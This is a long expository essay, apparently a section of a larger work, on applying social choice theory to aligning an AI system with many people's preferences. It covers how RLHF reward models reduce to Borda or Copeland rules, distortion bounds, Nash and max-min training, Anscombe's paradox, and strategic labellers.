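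*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about what utility function to give an AI system, takes the opposite view, arguing that the axioms are so basic that we should give up any intuition that supports adding a term for equality. This seems hasty, because someone can accept expected utility theory for her own choices and reasonably doubt that it governs how a group shares benefits.

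### When people disagree about what a policy will do

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. People who share an AI system may disagree about what it will do or what the consequences will be. For example, suppose persons 1 and 2 each own a shop. Under policy x, an assistant sends all customers to whichever shop proves faster at delivery. Under policy y, it divides them equally between the shops. Event E occurs if person 1's shop proves faster.

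| Policy | If E occurs | If E does not occur | Value to person 1, who puts E at 0.9 | Value to person 2, who puts E at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | 9 | 9 |
| y | (6, 6) | (6, 6) | 6 | 6 |

Both owners prefer x, so the Pareto condition requires the group to prefer it. But the total is 10 under x and 12 under y, whether or not E occurs. A group that weights the owners equally must therefore prefer y, however likely it thinks E is.

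Unequal weights can remove the conflict in this case. If the group gives person 1 twice the weight of person 2 and assigns E a probability of 0.9, x scores 19 and y scores 18. But if we double all of person 2's utilities, both owners still prefer x, while the group now ranks y higher, with 24 for y and 20 for x.

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) describes a general impossibility theorem. Suppose the individuals and the group all maximise expected utility, but the individuals have sufficiently different tastes and beliefs. If the group follows every unanimous strict preference, its utilities or its probabilities must be those of one of the individuals. The stronger Pareto condition, which also covers indifference, leads to a contradiction.

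Mongin thinks the group should give up the Pareto condition in such cases. He calls agreement "spurious" when people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some welcome it because they expect it to end the old way of life. Others value that way of life and expect it to survive. Mongin argues that their agreement gives an outside organisation no reason for or against building the bridge.

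*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) restricts the Pareto condition to alternatives for which everyone agrees on the probability of every outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two such alternatives, the group must be too. The paper proves that this condition holds exactly when the group's utilities are a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of their probabilities.

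The condition restricts the group's probabilities as well as its utilities. Suppose everyone gives some event a probability of one half. Each person is then indifferent between getting a prize if the event occurs and getting it if the event does not. The group must be indifferent too, so it must give the event a probability of one half. The rest of the proof extends this reasoning to other probabilities.

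The shop owners disagree about E, so the restricted condition does not require the group to prefer x. The group can weight the owners' utilities equally, use any average of their beliefs, and choose y. The weights on beliefs need not match the weights on utilities, so a group can rely more on an expert's predictions without giving more weight to the expert's welfare.

A stricter group could check whether any single belief would lead both owners to prefer x. Here none would, because person 1 would need to give E a probability above 0.6 and person 2 would need to give it one below 0.4. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), who use this idea in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that tastes can't be wrong, but that when people trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be mistaken.

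Averaging beliefs can mislead when people have different evidence. In an example from Mongin, two people each draw a ball from an urn, see only their own ball, and put it back. Suppose 5% of the balls are white and both people draw a white one. Each gives a 5% probability that the total number of white balls drawn is even, because that would require the other person to have drawn a white ball too. The average is also 5%, but anyone who hears both answers, including the two people themselves, can work out that both balls were white, so the total is even. A group should therefore share its evidence about a policy, such as test results, before averaging its members' predictions.

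### Weights that follow predictions

Critch and Russell, by contrast, accept policies like x. They consider people ("principals") who jointly own an AI system and still disagree after learning what the others believe. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake and 20 from half. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

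If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects a utility of 27. Dividing the cake equally would give each only 20. Critch and Russell prove that no robot with fixed weights can give both of them an expected utility of 27.

In their general theorem, a policy is Pareto optimal by each principal's own beliefs if, at every step, it maximises the sum over all principals of

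starting weight × probability the principal gave to what the system has observed × expected utility of the action by the principal's own beliefs.

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights are then in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, dividing it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. If principals have the same beliefs, their probabilities for each observation match, so the ratio never changes and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent that works this way and studied its behaviour in a simple environment.

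Small disagreements can have large effects over time. Suppose person 7 gives a 60% probability each month that use of the assistant will rise, and the other six people give 40%. Use rises in seven of the first ten months. Each rise multiplies person 7's weight relative to the others by 1.5, and each month without a rise divides it by 1.5. After ten months, person 7 counts about five times as much as anyone else. If the utilities in the original table still apply, that is enough to switch the assistant from P to Q, even though the usage figures don't affect how good either policy is for anyone.

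### Should stakeholders accept shifting weights?

The best argument for accepting them is that everyone consents: each party expects to gain when they make the agreement, and nobody has to admit to being wrong. Critch and Russell hope that attractive terms will persuade rival companies or countries to share a powerful AI system when they might otherwise race to build their own. If a race is likely and dangerous, even a deal based on spurious agreement may be better than no deal.

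The rule can also treat people alike at the start by giving everyone equal weight on a common scale. Anyone who predicts well then gains influence, so the weights become unequal. If the first person gains more weight than the second, the group starts to rank (1, 0) above (0, 1), even though the two people have only swapped places.

The loser may also refuse to honour the agreement. Critch and Russell note that the benefits depend on principals staying willing to uphold it once its implicit bets are settled. They do not address principals who retain some control over the system, leaving that case for later work. Such principals might influence what the system observes and so make their own predictions come true.

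Companies that can afford to lose might reasonably accept these risks, but the seven people have much less reason to. Person 7 might need protection from intrusion just as much after a run of bad predictions, and being wrong about usage figures doesn't make someone's welfare less important. People who can't give informed consent, such as children, have even less reason to bear the consequences of a bet somebody made for them.

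The group can reward accurate predictions without changing how much anybody's welfare counts. Suppose it starts with the average of the shop owners' beliefs and updates that average by the usual rules of probability. After E occurs, person 1's beliefs count nine times as much as person 2's in the group's later predictions, the same ratio as in the cake example, but the weights on their utilities stay equal.

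## Which rule does training on pooled feedback apply?

Developers who use pooled feedback merge many people's comparisons of responses, ignoring who made each one, and train one model on the result. In doing so, they apply an aggregation rule, even if they never chose one.

### The four steps of training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has four parts.

1. **Comparisons.** The model produces several responses to a prompt, and a person picks the better of two.
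2. **Reward model.** The developer fits a score r(y) for each response y. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted probability that a person prefers y to z is F(r(y) − r(z)), where F is the logistic curve. The developer chooses the scores that make the actual choices most probable.
3. **Optimisation.** The developer trains the language model to give responses with higher scores.
4. **Penalty.** The developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the language model as it was before this training.

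The third and fourth parts happen together. If k is the strength of the optimisation, the best policy gives each response y a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(k × r(y)). A larger k lets the policy move further from the reference model. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model but leads to the same policy in the idealised setting.

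### Why the reward follows the Borda count

Suppose P, R and Q are now three responses to one prompt, and the seven people rank them as they ranked the policies. Everyone compares every pair and always picks the response they prefer. The best-fitting scores are 1.02 for R, 0.82 for P and 0 for Q.

| Comparison | Actual share preferring the first | Share predicted by the reward model |
|---|---|---|
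| P against R | 57% | 45% |
| P against Q | 57% | 69% |
| R against Q | 86% | 74% |

The reward model predicts the wrong share for every pair, and it ranks R above P although a majority prefers P. But it correctly predicts the sum of each response's shares. For example, P's two actual shares add up to 114%, and so do its two predicted shares.

This always happens at the best fit. If a response wins more comparisons than the model predicts, raising its score improves the fit, and if it wins fewer, lowering its score does. At the best fit neither change can help, so for every response y,

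average over z of F(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of the share of people who prefer y to z.

The right-hand side is y's Borda score, expressed as the share of comparisons it wins. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so one response gets a higher reward than another exactly when its Borda score is higher. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

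Optimisation then amplifies the differences in scores. If the reference model gives the three responses equally often, an optimisation strength of 1 results in probabilities of 46% for R, 37% for P and 17% for Q. At a strength of 10, R gets 88% and P gets nearly all the rest.

### Why majority labels give Copeland's rule

Some developers ask several people about each pair and keep only the majority's answer. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects do this and treat the minority's answers as noise. The reward model then learns from data in which P always beats R and Q, and R always beats Q.

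The same equation still holds, but a response's share of comparisons won is now its share of majority contests won. Ranking alternatives by this number is Copeland's rule, named after Arthur Copeland. P wins two contests, R one and Q none, so P gets the highest reward. (In this example the scores would grow without limit unless the developer restrained them, but their order would be the same.)

Removing the minority's answers, which looks like data cleaning, therefore changes the winner from R to P. Either result is defensible, because there are reasonable arguments for both the Borda count and majority voting. But a developer who removes those answers is choosing majority voting and should say so.

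### Near-duplicate responses

In the earlier example, adding a slightly worse copy of P to the shortlist changed the Borda winner from R to P, and language models constantly produce such copies.

Suppose the seven people don't care how P's answer is worded, and R's and Q's answers are equally common among the remaining responses. R gets the highest reward if versions of P make up less than 60% of the responses from which the developer draws pairs, and P gets it if they make up more. R scores highly because it beats Q by six votes to one, but it is compared with Q less often as the share of versions of P grows. The result can therefore depend on how the reference model tends to phrase its responses.

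Halpern and colleagues describe a 2025 remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closest to it. Several wordings of P would then together count about as much as one, and adding another near-duplicate would change the rewards very little if similar responses get similar votes. The developer still has to decide what counts as similar. A program may classify two answers as similar because they differ only in the word "not", even though they mean opposite things.

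### How a unanimous preference can come out reversed

The link with the Borda count assumes that every response gets its own score. A real reward model has to score responses that weren't in its training data, so it calculates scores from features that many responses share. This can make it violate weak Pareto by scoring one response below another that everyone likes less.

In an invented example, five people compare four responses that differ in bluntness and clarity.

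| Response | Bluntness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 11 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 20 |

Three people like bluntness and two dislike it, all so strongly that clarity matters to them only when two responses are equally blunt, in which case they prefer the clearer one. A and B are equally blunt and A is clearer, so all five prefer A. For every other pair, three of the five prefer the blunter response. If the reward must be a weighted sum of the two features, the best fit gives bluntness a weight of about 0.19 and clarity about −0.006. Because the weight on clarity is negative, B gets a higher reward than A.

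A weighted sum predicts a more lopsided vote when the gap in bluntness is wider. D is much blunter than C, but both beat A by three votes to two. Treating clarity as a drawback brings the predictions closer to the votes, because D is the clearest response and C the least clear. A and B differ by only one point of clarity, so the comparison between them has little influence.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge et al., 2024) proves that such reversals can occur with a wide class of fitting methods, including the standard one. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to more flexible reward models in 2026. Real labellers are probably rarely unanimous, and developers often train the features as well as the weights. Even so, the result is a reason to test a reward model on pairs where nearly everyone agrees, and not to assume that the model keeps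 the good properties of the Borda count.

### How much welfare can be lost

Even a perfect Borda count can choose a response with low total welfare. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, explains that the Borda count gives too little weight to very strong preferences. A person's support for a response depends on how many others she ranks below it, so it cannot rise any further once she ranks that response first. In the paper's example, training on pooled preferences gave too little weight to a minority of low-income students who cared a great deal about information on Pell Grants (US government grants for students in financial need).

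Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the trained policy's average utility. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a person who values two responses at u and v chooses the first with probability F(β(u − v)). The higher β is, the more reliably people choose the response they prefer. They call β a temperature, although a higher temperature usually means more noise.

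They prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many responses. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to reward learning, achieves this bound. For the Borda count, and so for reward learning without the penalty, they prove an upper bound equal to its square.

| β | Chance of choosing the worst response over the best | Guarantee for Nash learning | Proven limit for the Borda count |
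|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

The true figure for the Borda count may be lower than its limit, but it is always worse than Nash learning's and grows at least in proportion to β when β is large.

The guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably, because noise in their choices gives some information about how strong their preferences are. Suppose β is 4.6, and 19% of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The remaining 81% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. Every response, including A, then wins almost exactly half its comparisons. The data therefore don't distinguish A from the other responses, although its average utility is about 2.3 times that of any other.

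The penalty for moving away from the reference model can make reward learning much worse. In a case based on the proof by Gölz and colleagues, nearly all comparisons involve a response c that the reference model hardly ever gives. Suppose that β is 4.6 and that 96.5% of people value c at 1, a at 0.22 and b at 0, while the other 3.5% value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Response b beats c in 4.4% of comparisons and a beats c in 4.3%, so b gets a higher reward than a. The penalty keeps the trained model from giving c often, so it chooses between a and b, and it picks b even though a's average utility is six times as high. In a similar case with a β of 10, the ratio is about 600. Distortion can grow exponentially with β, and it has no limit if the developer can choose arbitrarily which pairs people see.

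This result depends on a severe mismatch between the responses people compare and those the reference model gives. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) examines this mismatch and analyses reward learning with a cap on rewards, which its subtitle calls "a decent utilitarian aligner". Haghtalab co-authored both papers. The exponential bound is best read as a warning to collect comparisons of responses the model is likely to give. It does not show that ordinary training loses this much.

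### Nash learning

Nash learning aims to find the policy whose lowest win rate against any other policy is as high as possible, without giving each response a single score. In practice, the developer trains a model to beat responses from versions of itself. For a single prompt without a penalty, the result is a maximal lottery over responses, and in the seven-person example it would again choose P.

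Nash learning's better guarantee comes from comparing the trained policy directly with the best one. The trained policy wins at least half the time on average, which limits how far its average utility can fall below the best policy's. The Borda count compares the two policies only through their results against other responses, so the possible loss is counted twice. Adding exact copies of a response also doesn't change the result of Nash learning, but adding near-copies can.

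A policy can do well on average and still serve some groups poorly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They generated one comparison for each person in the training data and used other people's ratings to measure welfare. For each of six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise, they compared the average rating with what the best fixed mix of coffees for that group would achieve.

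| Method | Distortion for the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| Nash learning | 1.28 |
| Choosing a coffee at random | 1.12 |
| Different mixes for different groups | 1.08 |

Nash learning raised average welfare above that of random choice but lowered welfare for several groups. The third method, which the researchers developed, learns a mix for each group and combines the mixes for people who belong to more than one. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen characters. The worst-group figures were 1.36 for Nash learning, 1.74 for random choice and 1.07 for the group-based method.

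These are small, exploratory tests, and the researchers chose the coffee groups partly by judgement after looking at a sample of the data. Coffee also suits the group-based method unusually well, because one person's order doesn't affect anyone else, whereas the answers other people get may harm person 7.

### Max-min training

Max-min training sorts people into groups with similar preferences, fits a reward model for each and maximises the expected reward of the worst-off group. If the utilities in the seven-person table were the fitted rewards, it would choose Q, as leximin did.

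Comparisons alone can't justify that step because they don't fix a common zero for the groups' rewards. Wojtowicz and colleagues use their coin-tossing model as everyone's zero and require that nobody's welfare fall below a chosen floor. Max-min is the case with the highest floor that everyone can reach. They show that a floor has the same effect as giving extra weight in the sum to the people who would otherwise fall below it.

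In a test on real preferences over language-model responses, pooled training and the policy with the highest total welfare both left some people worse off than a coin toss would. Setting a floor on each person's welfare prevented this but reduced average welfare, because a small number of people had floors that were hard to meet. The test took people's preferences as known, so it is evidence about this trade-off but not about whether a developer can sort people into the right groups from a few comparisons each.

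Brodkey and colleagues point to another weakness. Protecting the worst-off group guarantees the other groups no more than that group gets, even if they could gain without making anyone worse off. They designed their own method to serve each group about as well as the best single mix for that group would.

### Ensembles that preserve disagreement

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and co-authors, 2025) proposes replacing the single reward model with a calibrated ensemble. This is a small set of reward models, fitted so that the weighted share of models preferring one response to another matches the share of people who do. The method doesn't require sorting people into groups.

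For the seven people, an ensemble of three models reproduces every vote exactly, whereas a single reward model got all three pairs wrong. The three models rank the responses P, R, Q (weight 4/7); R, Q, P (2/7); and Q, R, P (1/7). Another ensemble fits equally well, with the rankings P, R, Q (3/7); P, Q, R (1/7); and R, Q, P (3/7). None of its models ranks Q first, as person 7 does, so an ensemble can match the pooled votes perfectly and still leave out the view of someone who voted.

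The ensemble also does not determine which policy to use. Halpern and colleagues mention showing users several answers, letting each user pick a model, drawing a model at random, or turning the answers into a consensus statement. Preserving disagreement helps people who want to see a range of views, but a group that must deploy one policy still needs a rule for choosing it.

### Does pooling count people equally?

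Pooling doesn't use people's names, but it can still violate multi-profile anonymity if some people supply more labels than others. If persons 1 to 4 each label twice as many comparisons as the others, P's Borda total rises from 8 to 16 and R's only from 9 to 13, so P wins instead of R.

Wojtowicz and colleagues work out whose preferences count. Besides linear utilities, they assume that training and deployment involve the same mix of prompts and response pairs, and that the model chooses between two responses with the fitted probabilities. Pooled training then has the same effect on everyone's welfare as picking a random labeller for each choice and following that person's answer. The labeller is drawn from those who labelled that choice, with probability proportional to how many labels they gave.

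Somebody who gave 30% of the labels on every kind of prompt therefore decides 30% of the time. If people's shares differ between prompts, their influence does too. Person 7 might label hundreds of comparisons about tone and none about requests for other people's private details. Person 7 would have a large say in how the assistant talks but none in how it handles those requests, the decision that affects them most. Labels also matter more on prompts that come up often and in comparisons where the two responses differ a lot.

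If labellers always choose the response they prefer, nobody can gain by misreporting under this procedure. They can still gain by labelling more, unless the developer limits how much each person contributes.

The developer can correct the imbalance by weighting labels so that everyone has the same total influence on each kind of prompt. This requires a record of who gave each label, though a code name is enough. Weighting can't help people who gave no labels on a kind of prompt, or who were never asked. Unequal influence may sometimes be right, as when doctors label medical answers for accuracy, but the developer should then choose the weights deliberately rather than let them depend on who had time to label.

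### One prompt at a time

The results on the Borda count, Copeland's rule and distortion concern a single prompt. Gölz and colleagues assume that the model can give the best mix of responses to each prompt without affecting its behaviour on other prompts, and they don't address how to predict preferences on one prompt from those on another. Anthropic's account of how narrow training can have broad effects suggests that the assumption may fail.

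Nash learning compares complete policies, but only by their win rates on single responses. Public leaderboards have the same limitation. Chatbot Arena ranked whole language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' choices between two responses, so Gölz and colleagues also apply their results to it. Its top-ranked model could in principle be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one.

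Even perfect aggregation at every prompt can produce a policy that every member of the group rejects. In the software example, Ana preferred the careful policy although she liked each quick change better at the time. Suppose everyone were like Ana and labelled each change by its immediate effect. The labels would unanimously favour quick changes, so reward learning and Nash learning would both choose them, and everyone would get 5.5 instead of the 6 they would get under the careful policy. The training would therefore violate weak Pareto for policies, even though it satisfied it for responses.

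Labellers who understood the long-run effects could avoid this, but someone comparing two replies seldom sees those effects. Pooled training is therefore better suited to producing candidate policies than to choosing between them. A developer could train one model on individual labels, one on majority labels and one by the max-min method. The group could then compare what each model does over weeks of use.

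## Should the group vote on whole policies or on one behaviour at a time?

A group that compares complete models has to accept or reject each one as a whole. It could instead vote on each behaviour separately and ask the developer to build a policy from the winning answers. This needs no shortlist, but it can produce a policy that most of the group dislikes.

*Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) gives an example with five voters and three yes-or-no questions. Suppose the questions are whether an assistant should remember earlier conversations, whether it should criticise people's work bluntly, and whether it should give opinions on politics.

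| Voter | Remember | Be blunt | Give opinions | Agreements with YYY | Agreements with NNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y | N | N | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | N | Y | N | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | N | N | Y | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | Y | Y | Y | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | Y | Y | Y | 3 | 0 |

Each behaviour gets three votes out of five, so voting on one behaviour at a time produces YYY. But voters 1, 2 and 3 each disagree with two of the three parts of YYY. If people judge a policy by how many parts they agree with, NNN beats YYY by three votes to two, even though each part of NNN loses when voted on separately.

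This is Anscombe's paradox, which the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe described in 1976. Ostrogorski's paradox is more general and occurs when the package of majority answers loses to at least one other package, not necessarily its exact opposite. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) explains that the original version concerned political parties. Here, a party offering NNN would beat a party offering YYY in an election while taking the minority side on every question.

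If the group starts from NNN, a majority of three to two would approve changing the first answer to yes, then the second, then the third. The group would then have YYY, but a majority would prefer to return to NNN. No package is a Condorcet winner in this example.

### How serious is the paradox?

YYY still gets more agreements in total than NNN, nine against six. Switching to NNN would give voters 1, 2 and 3 one more agreement each, but voters 4 and 5 would lose three each. If every agreement is worth the same amount of welfare, separate majority votes have selected the package with the highest total welfare.

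Counting agreements also assumes that each voter cares equally about every behaviour. If voters 1, 2 and 3 each cared mainly about the one behaviour they voted for, all five voters would prefer YYY to NNN. Baharav and colleagues therefore let voters give the questions different weights.

Wagner's rule of three-fourths states that Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if the majority answers win at least three quarters of the votes on average. People then agree with at least three quarters of the package on average, whereas if more than half of them disagreed with most of it, the average would be below ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾. In the example, the majority answers win only 60%. Baharav and colleagues show that if every behaviour separately wins three quarters of the votes and people weigh the questions alike, no other package can beat the majority answers. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote*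 (2023) reports another safe case, in which no two voters differ on more than about 41% of the questions.

After counting the votes, a group can check whether these conditions hold and, if they don't, look for a compromise. Baharav and colleagues report that, when the questions count equally, there is always a package that agrees with the majority on more than half of them and doesn't lose a vote against the package with every answer reversed. YYN is such a package here. Four of the five voters agree with two of its three parts, although voter 3 agrees with none.

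### When one behaviour depends on another

The five voters had separable preferences, meaning that each voter's preferred answer to one question was the same whatever the group decided on the others. People often won't have separable preferences about an AI system. For example, someone may want detailed answers about medicines only if the assistant also adds warnings.

In an invented example, three people are deciding whether an assistant should recognise faces in photographs, search the web for people by name, and remember what users tell it about others. Each person most wants a different pair of these behaviours. All three people rank having all three behaviours last, because a stranger with a photograph could then compile a file on anybody. If they vote on each behaviour separately, and each person votes for the two in her preferred pair, every behaviour passes by two votes to one and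 the group gets the package that everyone ranks last.

This violates weak Pareto, which is worse than what happened to the five voters. YYY had the highest total, so no other package could have been better for all five.

The three people could vote on one behaviour at a time and announce each result before the next vote. If the first two passed, everyone would vote against the third. The order of the votes would determine which behaviour the group gave up.

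If the assistant could support only two of the three behaviours, the separate votes would still select all three, which nobody could build. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* mentions Slater's rule, which chooses the possible package closest to the majority answers, but here the three packages with two behaviours are equally close. Anthropic reports that training a model on one behaviour can change others, so developers may also be unable to set behaviours independently.

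### Who writes the menu?

People who vote on whole policies can consider how the parts fit together. But 20 yes-or-no behaviours make more than a million possible policies, so somebody has to choose a few for the group to compare.

Whoever writes the menu can have a lot of power. When the five voters vote honestly by majority rule, NNN beats YYY, YNN beats NNN, YYN beats YNN, and YYY beats YYN. The menu writer can therefore get any of these four policies by choosing which two to offer.

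The Borda count is vulnerable even if the menu includes every serious candidate. In the table below, the seven people who share an assistant choose from different menus. P′ is the slightly worse copy of P from the earlier example, and Q′ and Q″ are successively worse copies of Q.

| Menu | P's score | R's score | Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, R | 4 | 3 | P |
| P, R, Q | 8 | 9 | R |
| P, P′, R, Q | 15 | 12 | P |
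| P, P′, R, Q, Q′, Q″ | 23 | 24 | R |

The winner can change without anyone changing their mind about P and R. Removing Q, which had the lowest score, makes P the winner. Adding P′ has the same effect, and R's supporters can reverse it by adding two copies of Q.

Majority voting chooses P from each of the four menus because P beats every other policy head to head. It can't choose a policy that isn't on the menu. Letting every member propose a policy would help, but this is safer with majority voting than with the Borda count, which would reward members for proposing copies.

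### Misreporting and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

With the original menu, persons 1 and 2 could make P the Borda winner by pretending to rank R last, as in the earlier example, but this is risky. If persons 3 and 4 did the same, R's score would fall to 5 and Q's would rise to 8, tying with P. All four might then end up with Q, the policy they like least.

Changing the voting rule can't remove this problem completely. Suppose a rule accepts every possible set of rankings, always picks a single winner, and has at least three possible winners. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a rule either has a dictator, whose favourite among the possible winners always wins, or sometimes lets a person gain by misreporting her ranking. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved the theorem independently in the 1970s.

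The case of two people and three policies shows why. Suppose neither Ana nor Ben can ever gain by misreporting their ranking. Once Ana has reported hers, the policies Ben can still bring about with his own report are his menu. He must get his favourite policy on the menu, because otherwise he could gain by misreporting. The same assumption implies that a policy both rank first must win, and that Ben's menu depends only on which policy Ana ranks first.

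Suppose Ana ranks P first, and this leaves Ben a menu of P and R. If her full ranking is P, Q, R and his is Q, R, P, Ben picks R, Ana's last choice. She could do better by claiming to rank Q first, since Q would then win. This rules out a menu of exactly two policies, so Ben's menu must be either Ana's first choice alone or all three.

Ana is a dictator if Ben's menu always contains only her first choice, and Ben is a dictator if it always contains all three policies. Mixing the two doesn't work either, because Ana can then gain by misreporting her ranking. Suppose Ben's menu contains only P when Ana ranks P first, but all three policies when she ranks Q first. If her true ranking is Q, P, R and Ben ranks R first, the result is R. By claiming to rank P first, she would get P, which she prefers to R.

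This is a multi-profile result, meaning that somebody could gain by misreporting under some profile, which may not be the actual one. If the seven people use majority voting, nobody can gain, because persons 1 to 4 already get their favourite, P, and the other three can't stop P from winning both its contests by four votes to three, whatever they report. The theorem doesn't apply if everyone's preferences are single-peaked on a known scale, because the group can then choose the median voter's favourite and nobody can gain by misreporting.

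### Strategyproof rules for an AI model

Wojtowicz and colleagues look for strategyproof rules that choose how a model behaves, assuming that people's utilities are linear in known features. They show that every such rule works through menus, as in the proof above. The other participants' reports determine which model behaviours a person can obtain, and the rule must simultaneously give each person the one she likes best from her own menu. They do not list all the rules that meet this condition, and they note that finding a full list is a long-standing open problem even for lotteries over a few alternatives.

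In one large family of voting rules, called voting by issues, participants vote between two responses to each question the model will face. The votes can set the probability of each response by any formula under which extra support never makes a response less likely and unanimous support makes it certain. Majority voting on each question is one example. A participant does best by voting honestly every time, because her welfare is a sum over questions and her vote on each question can only move the result towards the response she votes for.

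A random dictatorship, which draws one participant by lottery and deploys that person's ideal model, belongs to this family. Drawing a new participant for each question gives each person the same expected welfare as drawing once. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can do the same without a lottery over people, because its own randomness can produce the same impact vector, which summarises its effects on everyone's welfare. In some cases, a single model can't match that vector exactly but can come as close as the developer likes.

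The earlier example of medical and legal questions shows that removing the incentive to lie can lower the total. One person had weights of 2 for detail and 1 for caution, and the other had −1 and 3. The policy with the highest total gave them 1.5 and 1. But if the second person claimed a weight of −3 for detail, a rule that maximises the total would stop giving detailed medical answers. The second person would then get 2 and the first −0.5. A random dictatorship removes the incentive to misreport. It gives detailed medical answers half the time and always gives cautious legal answers, which both people want. They get 0.5 and 1.5, so the total is 2 instead of 2.5.

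### What strategyproof rules cost

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the loss from a random dictatorship on four sets of real choices. They measured agreement as the average gap between the shares of people on each side of a question. The gap is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if the group splits evenly.

| Choices about | Agreement | Share of the best total welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% |
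| Language-model responses | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Recipients of donated food | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 0.41 | 41.8% |

These losses are substantial and have no upper limit. Suppose nine people would each gain 1 point if an assistant answered questions about a tenth person's private affairs, and the tenth would lose 100. Compared with tossing a coin at each question, always declining raises total welfare by 45.5 points. A random dictatorship answers nine times in ten and lowers the total by 36.4, and majority voting always answers and lowers it by 45.5. Every rule in this family has this problem because it ignores how much people care. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find such extreme patterns in their data, but the data did not include people like person 7, whose own privacy was at stake.

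### How far the linear-utility assumption carries the results

To test the assumption, Wojtowicz and colleagues added squared features to their model of each person's utility. This clearly improved predictions only for kidney allocation, where accuracy rose from 87.8% to 89.1%. They also calculated that, if the squared model were correct, a developer who maximised total welfare under the linear model would lose between 0.9% and 4% of it across the four datasets. Small errors in the shape of people's utilities therefore seem not to matter much.

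These tests concern preferences between two options in a single choice. The proof that honest voting is best also requires welfare to add up across questions, and richer features for each response can't guarantee that. The three people worried about files on strangers don't meet this condition. If one of them expects both behaviours to pass, and she likes them less as a pair, she may vote against one even though it is part of her favourite package. Honest voting then isn't always her best choice, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover this group.

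Even slight dependence between behaviours can matter. Border and Jordan studied policies that vary by degree along several dimensions, where a person's loss grows with the square of the policy's distance from her ideal. If the dimensions don't interact, the group can choose the median on each one, and this rule is strategyproof because nobody gains by misreporting. If people's preferences may include interactions, however small, every strategyproof rule that chooses a unanimous favourite when there is one is dictatorial, meaning that it always chooses the same person's favourite.

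### Labellers who want to steer the model

We have assumed so far that people report their preferences directly, but developers usually infer them from comparisons. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* points out that the labellers who make these comparisons become strategic once they understand the aggregation rule. Keeping the rule secret might discourage strategic answers, but it would also hide how the developer resolves disagreements.

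With pooled feedback, the simplest way to gain influence is to exaggerate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who prefers a response by 1 point picks it 73% of the time. If she answers as though she preferred it by 3 points, she picks it 95% of the time and pulls the model further towards her view. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about pooled training, more exaggeration always helps her. This is mildly dishonest, since she still favours the response she prefers, only more consistently, but it hides how strongly she prefers it.

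Other lies do more harm. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two labellers. Response A is worth ½ to each. Response B is worth ¾ to the first and nothing to the second. A has the higher total, but if the first labeller pretends to dislike the feature of A that the second one values, her reported value for A falls to 0. B then has the higher reported total, ¾ against ½, and she gets ¾ instead of ½. The same lie works against max-min training. In another example, one labeller destroys almost all of the group's welfare by claiming to love a feature that nobody cares about.

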